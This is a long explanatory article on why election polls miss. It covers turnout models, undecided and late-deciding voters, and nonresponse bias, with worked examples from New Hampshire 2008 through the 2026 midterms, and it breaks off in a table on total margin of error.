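A pollster can estimate each person's chance of voting instead of sorting people into voters and nonvoters. This requires data from an earlier election in which the researchers know who voted. The pollster uses a statistical model, usually a logistic regression, to estimate how strongly each characteristic or survey answer was associated with voting in that election, then applies the model to the people in the current poll to calculate their chances of voting.

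The probability is then the respondent's weight, so someone with a 30% chance of voting counts as 0.3 of a person. Suppose a poll has 100 supporters of A and 100 supporters of B. If A's supporters have an average probability of voting of 0.8 and B's have 0.6, the expected votes are 80 and 60, and A leads by 14 points instead of being tied.

This method uses every answer to every question and keeps people who seem unlikely to vote but sometimes do. It assumes that whatever predicted voting last time will predict it again. Trussler fitted a model to 2020 turnout, using only sex, race and age, and applied it to 2024. Of the 60% of people it ranked as most likely to vote, 74% voted, compared with 37% of the rest. Adding data from 2012 and 2016 made no real difference. Trussler left out the midterms because age probably affects turnout differently in midterms than in presidential elections.

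A turnout model for a primary should be based on earlier primaries, but there may be only one or two comparable ones. The Michigan pollster Steve Mitchell, whose firm got the state's 2026 Democratic primary wrong, blamed the shortage of reliable historical data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why the polls got it so wrong in two major Democratic primaries*. If a new candidate attracts people who have a 10% chance of voting according to an old model, the poll will count ten of them as one voter.

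### Voting history from the voter file

The voter file shows which elections each person has voted in, though not whom they voted for. A pollster can use it to limit a sample to people who have voted in, say, two of the last four primaries. Vendors also sell turnout scores that combine a person's voting history with other information. The polling firm Echelon Insights describes using these scores to balance or weight a sample to get the right mix of people who nearly always vote and people who seldom do.

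Some people overstate their voting because they want to look like good citizens, but this doesn't affect official records. In Pew's 2014 sample, 84% of people with a record of voting in the previous midterm turned out, compared with 36% of those without one.

Pew (2016) cites an estimate by Simon Jackman and Bradley Spahn that commercial voter files leave out at least 11% of adults. People who have moved recently are more likely to be missing. The files also differ from one another. When Pew Research Center matched its survey panel to five commercial files, the share of panelists who said they had voted in 2016 exceeded the share with a record of voting by 4 points in one file and by 13 in another.

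For a primary, voting history is probably the best information available, since it shows who has voted in a primary before. After Wisconsin's 2026 Democratic primary, in which the share of young voters was disputed, Morris's newsletter Strength In Numbers (2026) reweighted one pollster's interviews to match the voter file's data on who votes in August. The error fell from about 24 points to about 10.

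A sample of past primary voters contains no first-time primary voters. This does little harm if those voters are few or vote like everyone else. The method works worst when a candidate brings in a lot of new voters, which is also when people most want to know the poll results.

### How the models compare

Pew tried 16 versions of these models on its 2014 interviews. The correct estimate was a 3-point Republican lead, which was the margin in the original interviews among people who went on to vote. The table shows most of the estimates, with D marking a Democratic lead and R a Republican one. A random forest is a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees.

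| Model | Seven questions | Plus demographics and politics | With voting history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off score, top 60% | Tie | – | R+1 |
| Logistic regression, top 60% | D+2 | R+2 | R+2 |
| Random forest, top 60% | R+1 | R+7 | R+6 |
| Logistic regression, as weights | D+2 | R+2 | Tie |
| Random forest, as weights | R+1 | R+6 | R+3 |

A vendor's turnout score, used as a weight, gave R+4.

All of the models did better than counting every registered voter, which gave D+4. But their estimates ranged from D+2 to R+7, a 9-point spread from a single set of interviews and about as large as the average error of a presidential primary poll. Adding voting history improved most of the estimates, and Pew concluded that it helped more than anything else, as Rogers and Aida had also found.

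The test overstates how accurate the statistical models would be before an election, because Pew built them with records of who voted in 2014 and then used them to estimate the 2014 vote. One of the 16 models matched the target exactly, but that could be luck. The test also covered only one election, a midterm with unusually low turnout.

Evidence from published polls is weaker. Pasek and colleagues found that polls with detailed likely-voter models were slightly more accurate in 2024, but the difference was small and may reflect other things those pollsters do well. They also found that turnout rose from 2020 in counties that had backed Trump and fell in counties that had backed Biden, while most pollsters assumed that voters would be distributed across counties much as before. They attribute a moderate share of that year's overstatement of Democratic support to this error. Polls also understated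 the share of voters who had not voted in 2020, a group that leaned Republican.

### New York and New Jersey in 2025

New York City used ranked-choice voting in its June 2025 Democratic primary for mayor. In this system, officials eliminate the weakest candidates round by round and pass their votes to each voter's next choice. Andrew Cuomo, a former governor, led nearly all public polls, but Zohran Mamdani, a left-wing state legislator, beat him in the final round by 56.4% to 43.6%. A mid-June Marist poll had Cuomo winning that round by 55% to 45%, which missed the margin by 23 points. Emerson College's last poll, which finished a few days before the vote, had Mamdani ahead by 51.8% to 48.2% and missed the margin by 9 points.

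More than a million people voted, the most in a Democratic mayoral primary since 1989. Younger New Yorkers, who strongly favored Mamdani, turned out in unusually large numbers. If younger and older voters were 60 points apart, as in the worked example, a wrong electorate would explain Emerson's whole miss if the poll's share of younger voters was 15 points too low, which is a large error but a possible one. Explaining Marist's miss the same way would take an error of 38 points, which is hard to believe. Mamdani was gaining quickly in June, so much of that miss probably came from people who made up their minds after Marist interviewed them.

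New Jersey's governor's race in November 2025 was a general election, so pollsters could rely on party loyalty, but fewer people vote in odd-numbered years. The final Real Clear Politics polling average had the Democrat, Mikie Sherrill, ahead by 3 points, according to Newser's *Pollsters Didn't See the Democratic Wave Coming*. She won by 13. In Virginia's governor's race the same day, the average had Abigail Spanberger ahead by 10, and she won by about 15. Newser reports that many pollsters had used turnout models from recent elections in which few Democrats voted. In 2025 Democrats were much more energized, as they had been after Trump's first win in 2016.

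If each point of the electorate moves the lead by 1.8 points, a pollster would have to get the balance between past Harris and Trump voters wrong by more than 5 points to miss by 10. That is a large error, since the balance changed by about 3 points nationally between the 2024 and 2026 electorates, according to Morris's figures. Errors in the balance therefore probably explain only part of the New Jersey miss. The rest would have to come from people who hadn't voted in 2024, or from Trump voters who switched.

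### The 2026 midterms

The same thing happened nationally a year later. Polls from the last three weeks had Democrats ahead by about 9 points in the national House vote, and they were on track to win it by about 14 as the last votes came in. Across that vote and the races for Senate, House and governor, Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. Morris ranks the miss as the fourth largest in that period, after 2020, 1998 and 2016. Some Senate misses were much larger, at almost 10 points in Georgia and about 9 in Texas and North Carolina.

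Morris considered whether Democratic-leaning people were less likely to answer polls, or whether pollsters had reached the right people but misjudged which of them would vote. To test the first explanation, he used his own newsletter's poll, which weights its sample of all adults to match Trump's 1.5-point win in 2024. Respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026 had favored Harris by 5.2 points, close to the margin of about 5 points that the Voter Poll found among people who did vote. The definite voters in his poll also backed Democrats for the House by 15 points, close to the result, and about the same share of Trump voters had switched sides in both surveys. Morris concluded that the samples were sound but the turnout models were not, and that the models that relied most on past voting seem to have done worst.

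His figures allow a rough estimate of the error a wrong turnout model could cause. People who skipped the 2024 election but voted in 2026 favored Democrats by 71% to 25%. Democrats led by about 10 points among people who had voted in 2024 and by 14 points overall, so those who had skipped 2024 must have cast about 11% of the votes.

| Electorate that the pollster assumes | Democratic lead |
|---|---|
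| The actual one | 14 |
| Leaves out everyone who skipped 2024 | 10 |
| Includes them, but keeps 2024's balance of Harris and Trump voters | 9 |
| Makes both mistakes | 4 |

Either mistake alone comes close to the 9-point lead that the polls showed.

Simply asking people whether they would vote worked well this time, after doing poorly in 2014. Their answers showed that Democrats were more eager to vote than usual, which voting records could not show. In a survey from early October, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found that supporters of Democratic candidates were 17 points more likely than supporters of Republicans to be "extremely motivated" to vote. Over the previous five cycles, polls of likely voters had usually leaned more Republican than polls of all registered voters, but Strength In Numbers' *Likely voters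 lean more Democratic for November's midterms* (2026) had reported in July that this pattern was reversed, so pollsters who relied on past turnout were relying on the old pattern.

Weighting by past vote is sound for a sample of all adults, because the 2024 result is a fact about them. It becomes a problem when the pollster assumes that this year's voters will have the same balance of Trump and Harris voters. Many pollsters adopted the practice after they had underestimated Trump. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) raises the question of whether it is to blame, and cites a Pew analysis that nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 weighted on party or past vote. But Morris's own poll also used past vote, and still found an electorate that Harris had won by 5 points. *How the polls underestimated the Democrats* (Morris and Nir, 2026) also defends the practice.

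Morris admits that his test can't rule out every kind of nonresponse. If Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats were less willing to take surveys than other Trump voters, a comparison by 2024 vote would not show it. Most of his evidence also comes from a single poll, which he runs. Pew's own review, as quoted in Political Wire's *A First Look at How the Polls Did* (2026), gives him some support. It found that Democratic supporters were more likely than Republicans to take pre-election surveys, the opposite of what a simple nonresponse explanation would require.

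The British pollster Peter Kellner (2026) argues instead, in *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, that the polls missed because they misjudged how certain groups would vote. Polls that published an age breakdown had Democrats ahead by about 20 points among people under 30, while a New York Times analysis of 25,000 voters put the lead at 41. Kellner attributes about half of the miss to this gap, which is right if under-30s cast about 12% of the votes. He attributes most of the rest to Black and Asian voters, because the polls understated the Democratic lead by about 15 points among Black voters and 10 among Asian voters. These two contributions overlap, because some Black and Asian voters are under 30.

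Morris thinks the polls got the formula's shares wrong, and Kellner thinks they got the leads within groups wrong. The evidence doesn't cleanly separate these explanations, because a poll's lead among under-30s depends on which under-30s the pollster counts as voters. If a likely-voter model drops young people with no voting record, and they are more Democratic than other young people, the published lead for the age group will be too small even if the pollster interviewed a perfect sample. Kellner's figures would be evidence against Morris's explanation only if the lead was also too small among all the young people interviewed, before the pollster applied a turnout model.

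Pollsters also differed a lot in accuracy. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared final polls in six close Senate races. The New York Times/Siena polls missed by 2.1 points on average, and Emerson's, which covered four of the six, missed by 7.2. Every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrat. AtlasIntel ranked its own national House poll, which had Democrats ahead by 14.1 points, as the most accurate. Kellner credits the firm's online recruiting, which seems to have reached a better sample of young people. That would support his explanation.

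Voter files could help pollsters estimate how much of a poll's error came from mispredicting who would vote. Once states have updated the files, pollsters who know their respondents' names can look up who voted, as Pew did in 2014, and compare the lead among those voters with the lead they published.

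## Undecided voters and late changes of mind

A pollster can interview the right voters and still miss the margin if many of them haven't settled on a candidate. *Polling and the New Hampshire Primary* (Carsey School, 2019), by the New Hampshire pollsters David Moore and Andrew Smith, reports that 55% of Republican voters and 45% of Democratic voters were still unsure whom to vote for two months before the state's 2016 presidential primaries, and that 29% were still unsure two days before its 2012 Republican primary. In exit polls, a third or more of the state's primary voters have consistently said that they decided in the last three days, and one in six on the day itself.

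### Why preferences form late

Party labels don't help voters choose in a primary, so even loyal partisans have to learn about the candidates one by one, and the candidates tend to hold similar positions, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out. Many voters switch from one candidate to another, and a late advertisement or news story can move a lot of them at once. Steve Koczela, who runs the MassINC Polling Group, writes in CommonWealth Beacon that people who follow politics closely see stark differences between the candidates and can't imagine switching.

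Many primary candidates are also barely known. In February 2026, six months before Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, the Marquette Law School Poll (2026) found that 69% of voters hadn't heard enough about Francesca Hong, who later led the polls, to have an opinion of her. For David Crowley, who won, the figure was 72%. Even Mandela Barnes, who had run for the US Senate in 2022, was unfamiliar to 38%. Democrats probably knew these candidates a little better than voters as a whole, but Marquette's mid-July poll found that 45% of Democratic primary voters were still undecided.

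When a candidate withdraws, their supporters also have to choose again, and an endorsement from a trusted politician can lead undecided voters to make up their minds.

Voters who abandon a favorite with no chance of winning can also set off a "bandwagon" effect by making the strong candidates look stronger, which draws in more voters (Gelman's blog post *Why are primary elections hard to predict?*, 2025). Hillygus and Treul (2014) found that some voters in the 2008 presidential primaries strategically abandoned their favorite, and were more likely to do so if that candidate was trailing.

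A CBS News survey in New Hampshire that year suggests how weakly such voters are attached to their candidates. Two or three days before the Democratic primary, 46% of supporters of John Edwards, who was running third, said it was too early to be sure of their choice, compared with 29% of Barack Obama's and 17% of Hillary Clinton's, according to AAPOR's *An Evaluation of the Methodology of the 2008 Pre-Election Primary Polls* (2009). The survey reached only 48 Edwards supporters, so the figure for them is imprecise.

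### How undecided voters move the lead

Suppose a share *u* of the people in a poll are undecided. When they vote, a fraction *a* of them choose the poll's leader and a fraction *b* choose the runner-up. Then

final lead = lead in the poll + *u* × (*a* − *b*)

Undecided voters move the lead by their share of the electorate times their margin for one leading candidate over the other. If they break 65 to 15, with the other 20% going to minor candidates, that margin is 50 points. The lead then moves by 15 points if 30% of voters are undecided, but by only 2.5 points if 5% are.

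The larger share of undecided voters in primaries accounts for a good part of why polls miss by more in primaries than in general elections. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (Bon, Ballard and Baffour, 2019) reports that between 2.7% and 5.1% of people in national polls were undecided in the last week before the presidential elections from 2004 to 2016. Even a very lopsided split among so few people causes little polling error. In Marquette's last poll before the Wisconsin primary, by contrast, 34% were undecided, and *A Look at 2026 Primary Polling in Wisconsin* (Marquette Law School Poll, 2026) concludes that the vast majority of late deciders went to Crowley.

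The formula assumes that undecided people vote, so they matter less if many of them stay home. But the published undecided share leaves out people who name a candidate they could easily drop. Pollsters usually ask how people would vote if the election were today, and most respondents give some name. The final polls of New Hampshire's 2008 Democratic primary had about 6% undecided, yet 38% of voters told the exit poll that they had decided in the last three days. People who switch also change the margin more than people who were undecided, because each one takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to another. If 5% of the electorate moves from the leader to the runner-up, the lead falls by 10 points.

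### Rules for allocating undecided voters

Pollsters can leave out undecided voters and rescale the rest to 100%, divide the undecided among the candidates in proportion to existing support, split them evenly between the top two, or ask them which way they lean. The first two methods give the same result. Splitting them evenly leaves the published lead unchanged.

If a poll has candidate A at 40%, B at 20%, others at 10% and 30% undecided, splitting the undecided voters evenly between A and B gives 55% to 35%, still a 20-point lead. Splitting them in proportion to each candidate's current support gives 57% to 29%, a lead of almost 29 points. The accuracy of each rule depends on whether and how the undecided voters vote.

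| How the undecided voters break | Actual lead for A | Error of the even split | Error of the proportional split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 to 15 for A | 35 | 15 | 6 |
| Like everyone else (57 to 29 for A) | 29 | 9 | 0 |
| Evenly | 20 | 0 | 9 |
| 65 to 15 for B | 5 | 15 | 24 |

The proportional split does very badly when undecided voters go to the trailing candidate. This may well happen when the leader is the best-known candidate, because voters who know the leader and are still undecided may be looking for someone else.

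Asking undecided voters which way they lean provides real information, but the answers can mislead. In Marquette's last Wisconsin poll, counting leaners raised Hong from 38% to 46%, but she finished with 39%. In New Hampshire in 2008, polls that asked a follow-up question ended with slightly more undecided voters than polls that asked only once (7% against 6%), and were about equally accurate. The pollsters also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the follow-up.

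Bon and colleagues review the research on allocating undecided voters, which is thin and comes from general elections. Fenwick and colleagues found some benefit in assigning undecided voters to candidates in a 1982 study, but Hoek and Gendall found in 1997 that doing so didn't improve forecasts. Of the methods Visser and colleagues compared in 2000, leaving undecided voters out did worst, which also counts against splitting them proportionally.

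Bon and colleagues analyzed 1,905 state polls from the presidential elections of 2004 to 2016. They estimated the polling error in each state and how much of it was associated with the number of undecided voters. In 2016, they estimated that undecided voters contributed 2.1 points to the error in the Republican's share of the two-party vote, or about 4 points to the error in the margin. In the earlier elections, the contribution was between 0.3 and 1.0 points on the share. Splitting undecided voters evenly between the candidates was not consistently better or worse across states in 2016 than splitting them in proportion to each candidate's support.

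The 2016 estimate of 2.1 points looks too high. In the model, 5.5% of voters were undecided on election day, and they would have to break about 88 to 12 to move a candidate's share that much in a state where everyone else split evenly. The estimate probably includes errors from other sources, such as samples with too many college graduates. Bon and colleagues say they found an association, not a cause.

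Their main recommendation, to stop fixing the split in advance, still holds. A forecaster can instead draw the net split at random many times and see how much the lead varies. If the net split has a standard deviation of 40 points, a 30% undecided share adds 12 points of uncertainty to the lead, and a 5% share adds 2.

### The 2020 Democratic primaries

The 2020 primaries show how much a few days can matter. Clinton and colleagues broke down, by contest, the errors of polls from the last two weeks.

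| Contest | Date | Polls | Polls whose leader won | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | February 3 | 14 | 64% | 4.6 |
| New Hampshire | February 11 | 31 | 97% | 6.3 |
| Nevada | February 22 | 7 | 86% | 6.3 |
| South Carolina | February 29 | 14 | 100% | 16.8 |
| Super Tuesday (14 contests) | March 3 | 76 | 61% | 12.7 |
| Later contests (10) | After March 3 | 49 | 100% | 8.3 |

Outside South Carolina and Super Tuesday, the average error was 7.0 points.

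South Carolina congressman James Clyburn endorsed Joe Biden on February 26, three days before the state voted. All the polls already had Biden ahead, but they badly understated his margin. Pete Buttigieg withdrew on March 1 and Amy Klobuchar on March 2, and both endorsed Biden. Fourteen contests took place on March 3. By then, pollsters had finished nearly all their interviews, many of them with people who had picked a candidate no longer running.

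The same formula applies to supporters of candidates who withdraw. If Buttigieg and Klobuchar had together held 15% of a state's voters, and 60% of those voters had moved to Biden and 20% to his main rival, Bernie Sanders, the margin would have shifted 6 points toward Biden. That is about the difference between the Super Tuesday error and the 7.0-point average elsewhere.

Clinton and colleagues also compared polls that ended in the final week with polls that ended the week before. In South Carolina, the earlier polls had more than twice the error of the later ones. In New Hampshire, they had nearly three times the error, probably because most of them were taken too early to reflect the reaction to Iowa. In Iowa itself, timing made almost no difference. Final-week polls of the Super Tuesday states were only slightly better than earlier ones, and the difference could have been due to chance.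 Polling late helps when the decisive event has already happened, and it mostly hadn't when the final-week Super Tuesday polls were taken.

Clinton and colleagues conclude that late events, rather than the polls' methods, caused the large errors. The timing supports this conclusion, but they had no data on individual voters changing their minds. The 7.0-point average also cannot be compared fairly with other years' averages, because it leaves out the worst contests, and dropping those would improve any year's record.

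### New Hampshire, 2008

The best-studied polling miss in a primary came in the New Hampshire Democratic primary of January 8, 2008, five days after Obama won the Iowa caucuses. All 13 final polls showed him ahead of Clinton, by between 1 and 13 points, and his average lead was 37% to 30%. Clinton won 39% to 36%.

In the 2008 New Hampshire Democratic primary, the polls had Obama's share almost exactly right and Clinton's 9 points too low, and they missed the margin by about 10 points. That is not much worse than usual for a primary. Polls of Iowa's Democratic caucuses had missed the margin between Obama and Clinton by about 9 points, but drew less criticism because several of them correctly had Obama ahead. The New Hampshire polls did well in the Republican primary on the same day, when they had John McCain ahead of Mitt Romney by about 5 points and he won by 5.

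AAPOR appointed a committee, chaired by Michael Traugott of the University of Michigan, to find out what had gone wrong. The committee tested the possible explanations one at a time.

| Explanation | Main evidence | Committee's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Polls ended too early | 38% of voters decided in the last three days; most polls missed the campaign's last day | Compelling evidence of an important contribution |
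| Ballot order | Clinton's name was near the top of a list of 21, Obama's near the bottom | One of the most likely explanations |
| Faulty weighting | Weighting made three of four polls less accurate | Explains some of the error |
| Nonresponse | Samples had too few union households and people without degrees, who favored Clinton | Possibly substantial, but inconclusive |
| Faulty likely-voter models | Gallup's raised Obama's lead from 5 points to 13 | Explains much of Gallup's error, but no one else's |
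| Respondents hid their real choice from Black interviewers | Obama led by 14 points with Black interviewers and by 1 with white ones | A small part at most |
| Independents left for the Republican primary | Their share of Democratic voters was close to what polls expected | Little support |
| No interviews with people who had only cell phones | Gallup included them and did no better | No support |
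| Order of names in the question | Most polls randomized it | No support |
| Pressing undecided voters to choose | Made no difference to accuracy | No support |

The size of some of these effects can be estimated. Black interviewers conducted 304 of the 2,072 interviews in the three polls that recorded the interviewer's race. If all respondents had answered as those with white interviewers did, Obama's lead in those polls would have fallen from about 3 points to 1. For ballot order, the committee relied on Jon Krosnick of Stanford University, who estimated from earlier New Hampshire primaries that Clinton gained at least 3 points from being listed near the top. But she was also near the top of the ballot in South Carolina and Wisconsin, where she did worse than the polls had suggested. The committee thought that New Hampshire's much longer list of candidates might explain the difference.

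The evidence for a late shift is mixed. On January 7, Clinton became emotional while answering a voter's question in a Portsmouth café, and television networks showed the video widely. Most pollsters had finished interviewing by then. Of the Clinton voters whom Gallup interviewed again after the primary, 15% said the video had been a factor in their vote.

The exit poll, however, suggests that late decisions did not cause the miss. The 17% of voters who decided on election day favored Clinton by 39% to 36%, and the 21% who decided in the two days before favored Obama by 37% to 34%. These two groups roughly cancel out, and Clinton won by 3 points overall, so voters who said they had decided earlier must have favored her by about 5. If they remembered correctly, the polls were wrong about people who had already decided. The committee warned that voters may misremember. Someone who had long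 supported Clinton, wavered after Iowa and then came back might well say that they had decided months ago.

The committee's report is inconsistent about the late shift. The committee calls the evidence "compelling" in its table of verdicts, but in its conclusions it lists the late shift among the explanations it had no data to assess. The report is inconsistent about ballot order in the same way.

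The committee couldn't settle the matter mainly because it lacked data. It had individual responses for seven of the surveys it studied across four states, and only four of those seven were from New Hampshire. No pollster provided call records, which would have shown whom it had failed to reach. Only eight of the 13 New Hampshire pollsters disclosed a response rate, and they had calculated it in different ways. Some pollsters had combined their turnout model and demographic weights into one number, so nobody could tell which had caused the error. Three of the 21 organizations that the committee asked for information had sent nothing by the time it did its analysis. With so little data, the committee couldn't test several explanations together to see how they overlapped.

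### Changed minds and mistaken polls

A poll measures what people intend to do when they are interviewed. If they later change their minds, the forecast can be wrong even if the poll was accurate. Better sampling or weighting cannot prevent this error, so the only remedies are to interview later or to put a wider range around the forecast. Interviewing later does not correct an unrepresentative sample.

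Late movement can explain a polling miss, but the explanation needs checking. Pollsters have an incentive to offer it because it clears their methods. After the Wisconsin primary, the former Obama strategist David Axelrod told Axios that many polls were "taken too early to capture the movement" (*Pollsters missed again in Wisconsin*, 2026). Bon and colleagues report that an inquiry into the British polls' miss in the 2015 general election found that late deciders accounted for at most 1 point of the error and that unrepresentative samples were the main cause.

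When two ordinary polls differ, forecasters can't tell whether voters changed their minds or the samples were different. A recontact survey avoids this problem by interviewing the same people twice. The result depends only on the people whose answers changed, and there are usually few of them.

Between January 11 and 29, Gallup re-interviewed people from its New Hampshire pre-election poll, including 740 who had planned to vote in the Democratic primary and had done so. Before the primary, 37.7% of these voters backed Obama and 35.4% backed Clinton. Afterwards, 37.3% said they had voted for Obama and 39.5% for Clinton, a shift of 4.5 points in the margin toward Clinton. The margin of error on that shift, calculated from the number of people who switched between each pair of candidates, is about 3.5 points, ignoring any loss of precision from weighting. With two separate samples of 740, it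 would have been about 9 points, too large to detect the shift.

Most of the movement to Clinton came from other candidates' supporters. Of the people who voted for her, 6% had previously backed Obama, 6% had backed Edwards, and 2% had been undecided. No rule for allocating undecided voters would have predicted the switches from Obama and Edwards.

The re-interviews also make it possible to split up Gallup's 16-point error. Its published poll had Obama ahead by 13 points, and he lost by 3. Changes of mind account for about 4.5 points of the miss. Most of the rest, about 11 points, is the difference between the published lead and the 2.3-point lead Obama had among the 740 before they voted. That difference comes from Gallup's weighting and likely-voter model, and from any differences between the people who were re-interviewed and those who weren't. So most of Gallup's miss was a failure of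 measurement. If the same 4.5-point shift applied to the other polls, it would explain a little under half of their average error of 10 points.

The 4.5 points may overstate how many voters changed their minds, because people interviewed after an election sometimes claim to have voted for the winner, in this case Clinton. Anyone who picked her because her name was near the top of the ballot would also appear to have changed their mind late, so adding the ballot-order effect to the 4.5 points could count some voters twice.

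The CBS News survey also interviewed the same people twice, in November and on January 5 and 6. Only half of Obama's January supporters had backed him in November, compared with 87% of Clinton's. This suggests that Obama's surge was real, and that the final polls measured it at or near its peak. Polls taken before the Iowa caucuses were slightly closer to the New Hampshire result than those taken after. But CBS News stopped interviewing before the last two days, so its survey couldn't show whether the surge faded.

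A recontact survey that ends before the vote misses any later changes of mind. In *I re-analyzed the raw data from Wisconsin's primary polls*, Morris (2026) found that Hong's margin over Crowley fell by about 7 points in ten days among 633 people who answered twice, but the second round ended five days before the primary. Re-interviewing people after they vote would capture those later changes. It would still miss the people who refused the first interview, and if they differ from everyone else, both rounds will be wrong in the same direction.

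## People who do not answer polls

Most people never give a pollster an interview. Adam Carlson, a Democratic pollster who runs Zenith Research, told the Washington Examiner that pollsters using live callers are lucky to get a response from 0.3% of their attempts. When so few people answer, a tiny difference in how willing two candidates' supporters are to respond can produce a large false lead.

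### How a false lead arises

Suppose candidates A and B are tied, and a pollster tries to reach 100,000 supporters of each. Of A's supporters 0.4% reply, and of B's supporters 0.3%. The sample then has 400 people for A and 300 for B, so A leads by 57% to 43%. The 14-point lead comes from one extra reply per thousand of A's supporters. The sampling margin of error on the lead is about 7 points, so the lead looks real. Contacting ten times as many people would cut that margin to about 2 points and leave the false lead at 14 points.

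For the general formula, let ρ be each voter's probability of replying, and let *y* be 1 for A's supporters and 0 for everyone else. A's expected share of the sample is the average of ρ × *y* across all voters, divided by the average of ρ. A's true share is the average of *y*. Subtracting the true share from the expected share gives

bias in A's share = cov(ρ, *y*) / ρ̄

where ρ̄ is the average response rate and cov(ρ, *y*), the covariance, is the average of ρ × *y* minus the product of the two averages. It is positive if A's supporters are more willing to reply than other people, and zero if they are equally willing. In the example, the average of ρ × *y* is 0.002 and the product of the averages is 0.0035 × 0.5, or 0.00175. The covariance is 0.00025, and dividing it by 0.0035 gives 0.071. The poll overstates A's share by 7 points and A's lead by 14.

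A given gap in willingness to answer polls causes a larger error as the response rate falls, because the response rate is in the denominator. The table keeps the gap at one person in a thousand. According to Strength In Numbers, the Pew Research Center's telephone polls had response rates of 36% in 1997 and 6% in 2018.

| Average response rate | A's supporters | B's supporters | False lead for A in a tied race |
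|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 36.05% | 35.95% | 0.1 points |
| 6% | 6.05% | 5.95% | 0.8 points |
| 1% | 1.05% | 0.95% | 5 points |
| 0.35% | 0.40% | 0.30% | 14 points |

A low response rate does not cause bias by itself, though. The bias depends only on the ratio between the two groups' rates, so rates of 40% and 30% would also give a false lead of 14 points. A high rate does not guarantee accuracy either. The American National Election Study, an academic survey, got a response rate of 36.7% in 2020, far higher than commercial pollsters get. It had Joe Biden ahead by 11.2 points, but he won by 4.5. Response rates of about 39% among Biden's voters and 34% among Donald Trump's would be enough to produce that error. The study's staff later found that Trump supporters had been less likely to answer, and less likely to finish the interview if they did.

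### What weighting can repair

Weighting works when the pollster can identify the groups that reply too rarely. Suppose a race is tied because half of the voters are college graduates, who favor A by 60% to 40%, and the other half favor B by the same margin. If 0.4% of graduates and 0.3% of everyone else reply, regardless of which candidate they support, graduates make up 57% of the sample and A leads by 3 points. Weighting graduates down to half of the sample restores the tie.

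Now suppose instead that willingness to respond depends on which candidate people support. In both groups, A's supporters reply at 0.4% and B's at 0.3%. Graduates make up 51% of this sample, so its education mix looks nearly perfect. But A has 67% of the sampled graduates instead of 60%, and 47% of the others instead of 40%. Weighting on education reduces A's false lead only from 14.3 points to 13.7. The remaining bias is the average of the biases that the same formula gives within each group.

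Weighting can even make the error larger. Peter Enns and Joey Marshall of the survey firm Verasight give the example of a poll with too few less-educated people, where those who do answer are unusually interested in politics. Suppose that interest leads these respondents to favor A by 60% to 40%, while less-educated voters as a whole are tied. If less-educated people are 30% of the sample but half of the electorate, weighting them up raises A's false lead from 6 points to 10.

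In a general election, pollsters can reduce the error from nonresponse by weighting on party and past vote, which works well because the groups are almost unanimous. Suppose 0.4% of A's supporters respond to a poll but only 0.3% of B's do. In a group that supports A by 95% to 5%, the poll overstates A's share by only about 1 point, compared with 7 points in an evenly divided group.

Pollsters still have to choose a target when they weight by party. Strength In Numbers reweighted its own national polls from May to July 2026 using several reasonable definitions of party, and the Democratic lead for the House ranged from 7.1 to 9.2 points.

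### The 2020 general election

The 2020 election showed that party and past vote aren't always enough. After polls overstated Biden's margin by about 4 points, AAPOR's task force tried to work out why. In Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, it ruled out several explanations as main causes:

- Late deciders were few, and they split about evenly between Biden and Trump.
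- Most pollsters had weighted on education, a step that many had skipped in 2016. Of the 317 late state polls that described their weighting, 92% did so.
- Trump voters who lied to interviewers could not explain the pattern, because polls without interviewers also overstated Democrats, and the errors were larger in races for senator and governor than in Trump's own.
- Likely-voter models were not at fault, because voter files showed that supporters of Trump and Biden were equally likely to vote after saying they would.

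The task force then reweighted individual interviews to match the actual result and looked at how the makeup of the sample changed. The mix of age, race, sex and education hardly changed, but the shares of Republicans and of 2016 Trump voters rose a lot. Trump's 2016 margin in the reweighted sample was much larger than his real one, so weighting to the actual 2016 vote would not have fixed the polls.

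One possible reason is that the Trump voters who answered polls differed from those who didn't. If 9% of the 2016 Trump voters in the polls had switched to Biden, but only 6% of all 2016 Trump voters had, even polls weighted correctly by past vote would have overstated Biden's lead by about 3 points. Clinton and colleagues thought this plausible because Trump had told his supporters that polls were fake, and refusing one could have become a political act. The polls may also have mishandled the many new voters. The task force concluded that nonresponse caused at least some of the error, but it couldn't determine which kind of nonresponse was responsible because nobody knew how the people who refused had voted.

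Primary pollsters lack even these benchmarks. They can ask respondents about ideology, which often divides a party's voters, but no government office counts liberals and moderates, so pollsters have no official figure to weight the answers to. Exit polls from earlier primaries are the nearest substitute, but they are also surveys, and they cover a different electorate.

### The worst case

The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski think that pollsters should publish a number for this uncertainty. In Dominitz and Manski (2024), *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error in Election Polls*, they start by assuming nothing at all about the people who don't answer. Let *r* be the response rate and *p* the candidate's share among those who answer. The people known to support the candidate are then a fraction *r* × *p* of the population. The remaining 1 − *r* might all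 oppose the candidate or all support them, so the true share lies between

*r* × *p* and *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*)

In a New York Times/Siena poll from the summer of 2024, interviewers called more than 113,000 voters and reached 1,532, a response rate of 1.4%. Among those who chose a candidate, 54.4% backed Trump. Without any assumptions about the people who didn't respond, his support among everyone called could be anywhere from 0.8% to 99.4%. Weighting doesn't narrow this range, because the preferences of people who didn't respond are also unknown within each group.

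If a pollster must give one number, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the bounds, here 50.1%, because it keeps the worst possible error as small as it can be. They add a "total margin of error", which combines the sampling error with the largest possible error from nonresponse:

½ × √( *r*² / *N* + (1 − *r*)² )

*N* is the number of respondents. For this poll, the result is 50.1% plus or minus 49.3 points. The conventional version would be 54.4% plus or minus 2.5 points. Interviewing more people would make no visible difference, because the second term accounts for almost all of the total.

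They don't expect pollsters to stop there. A pollster who can defend some assumption about the people who refused can narrow the range.

| Assumption about those who did not answer | Estimate for Trump | Total margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1% | 49.3 |
| Between 30% and 70% of them support Trump | 50.1% | 19.7 |
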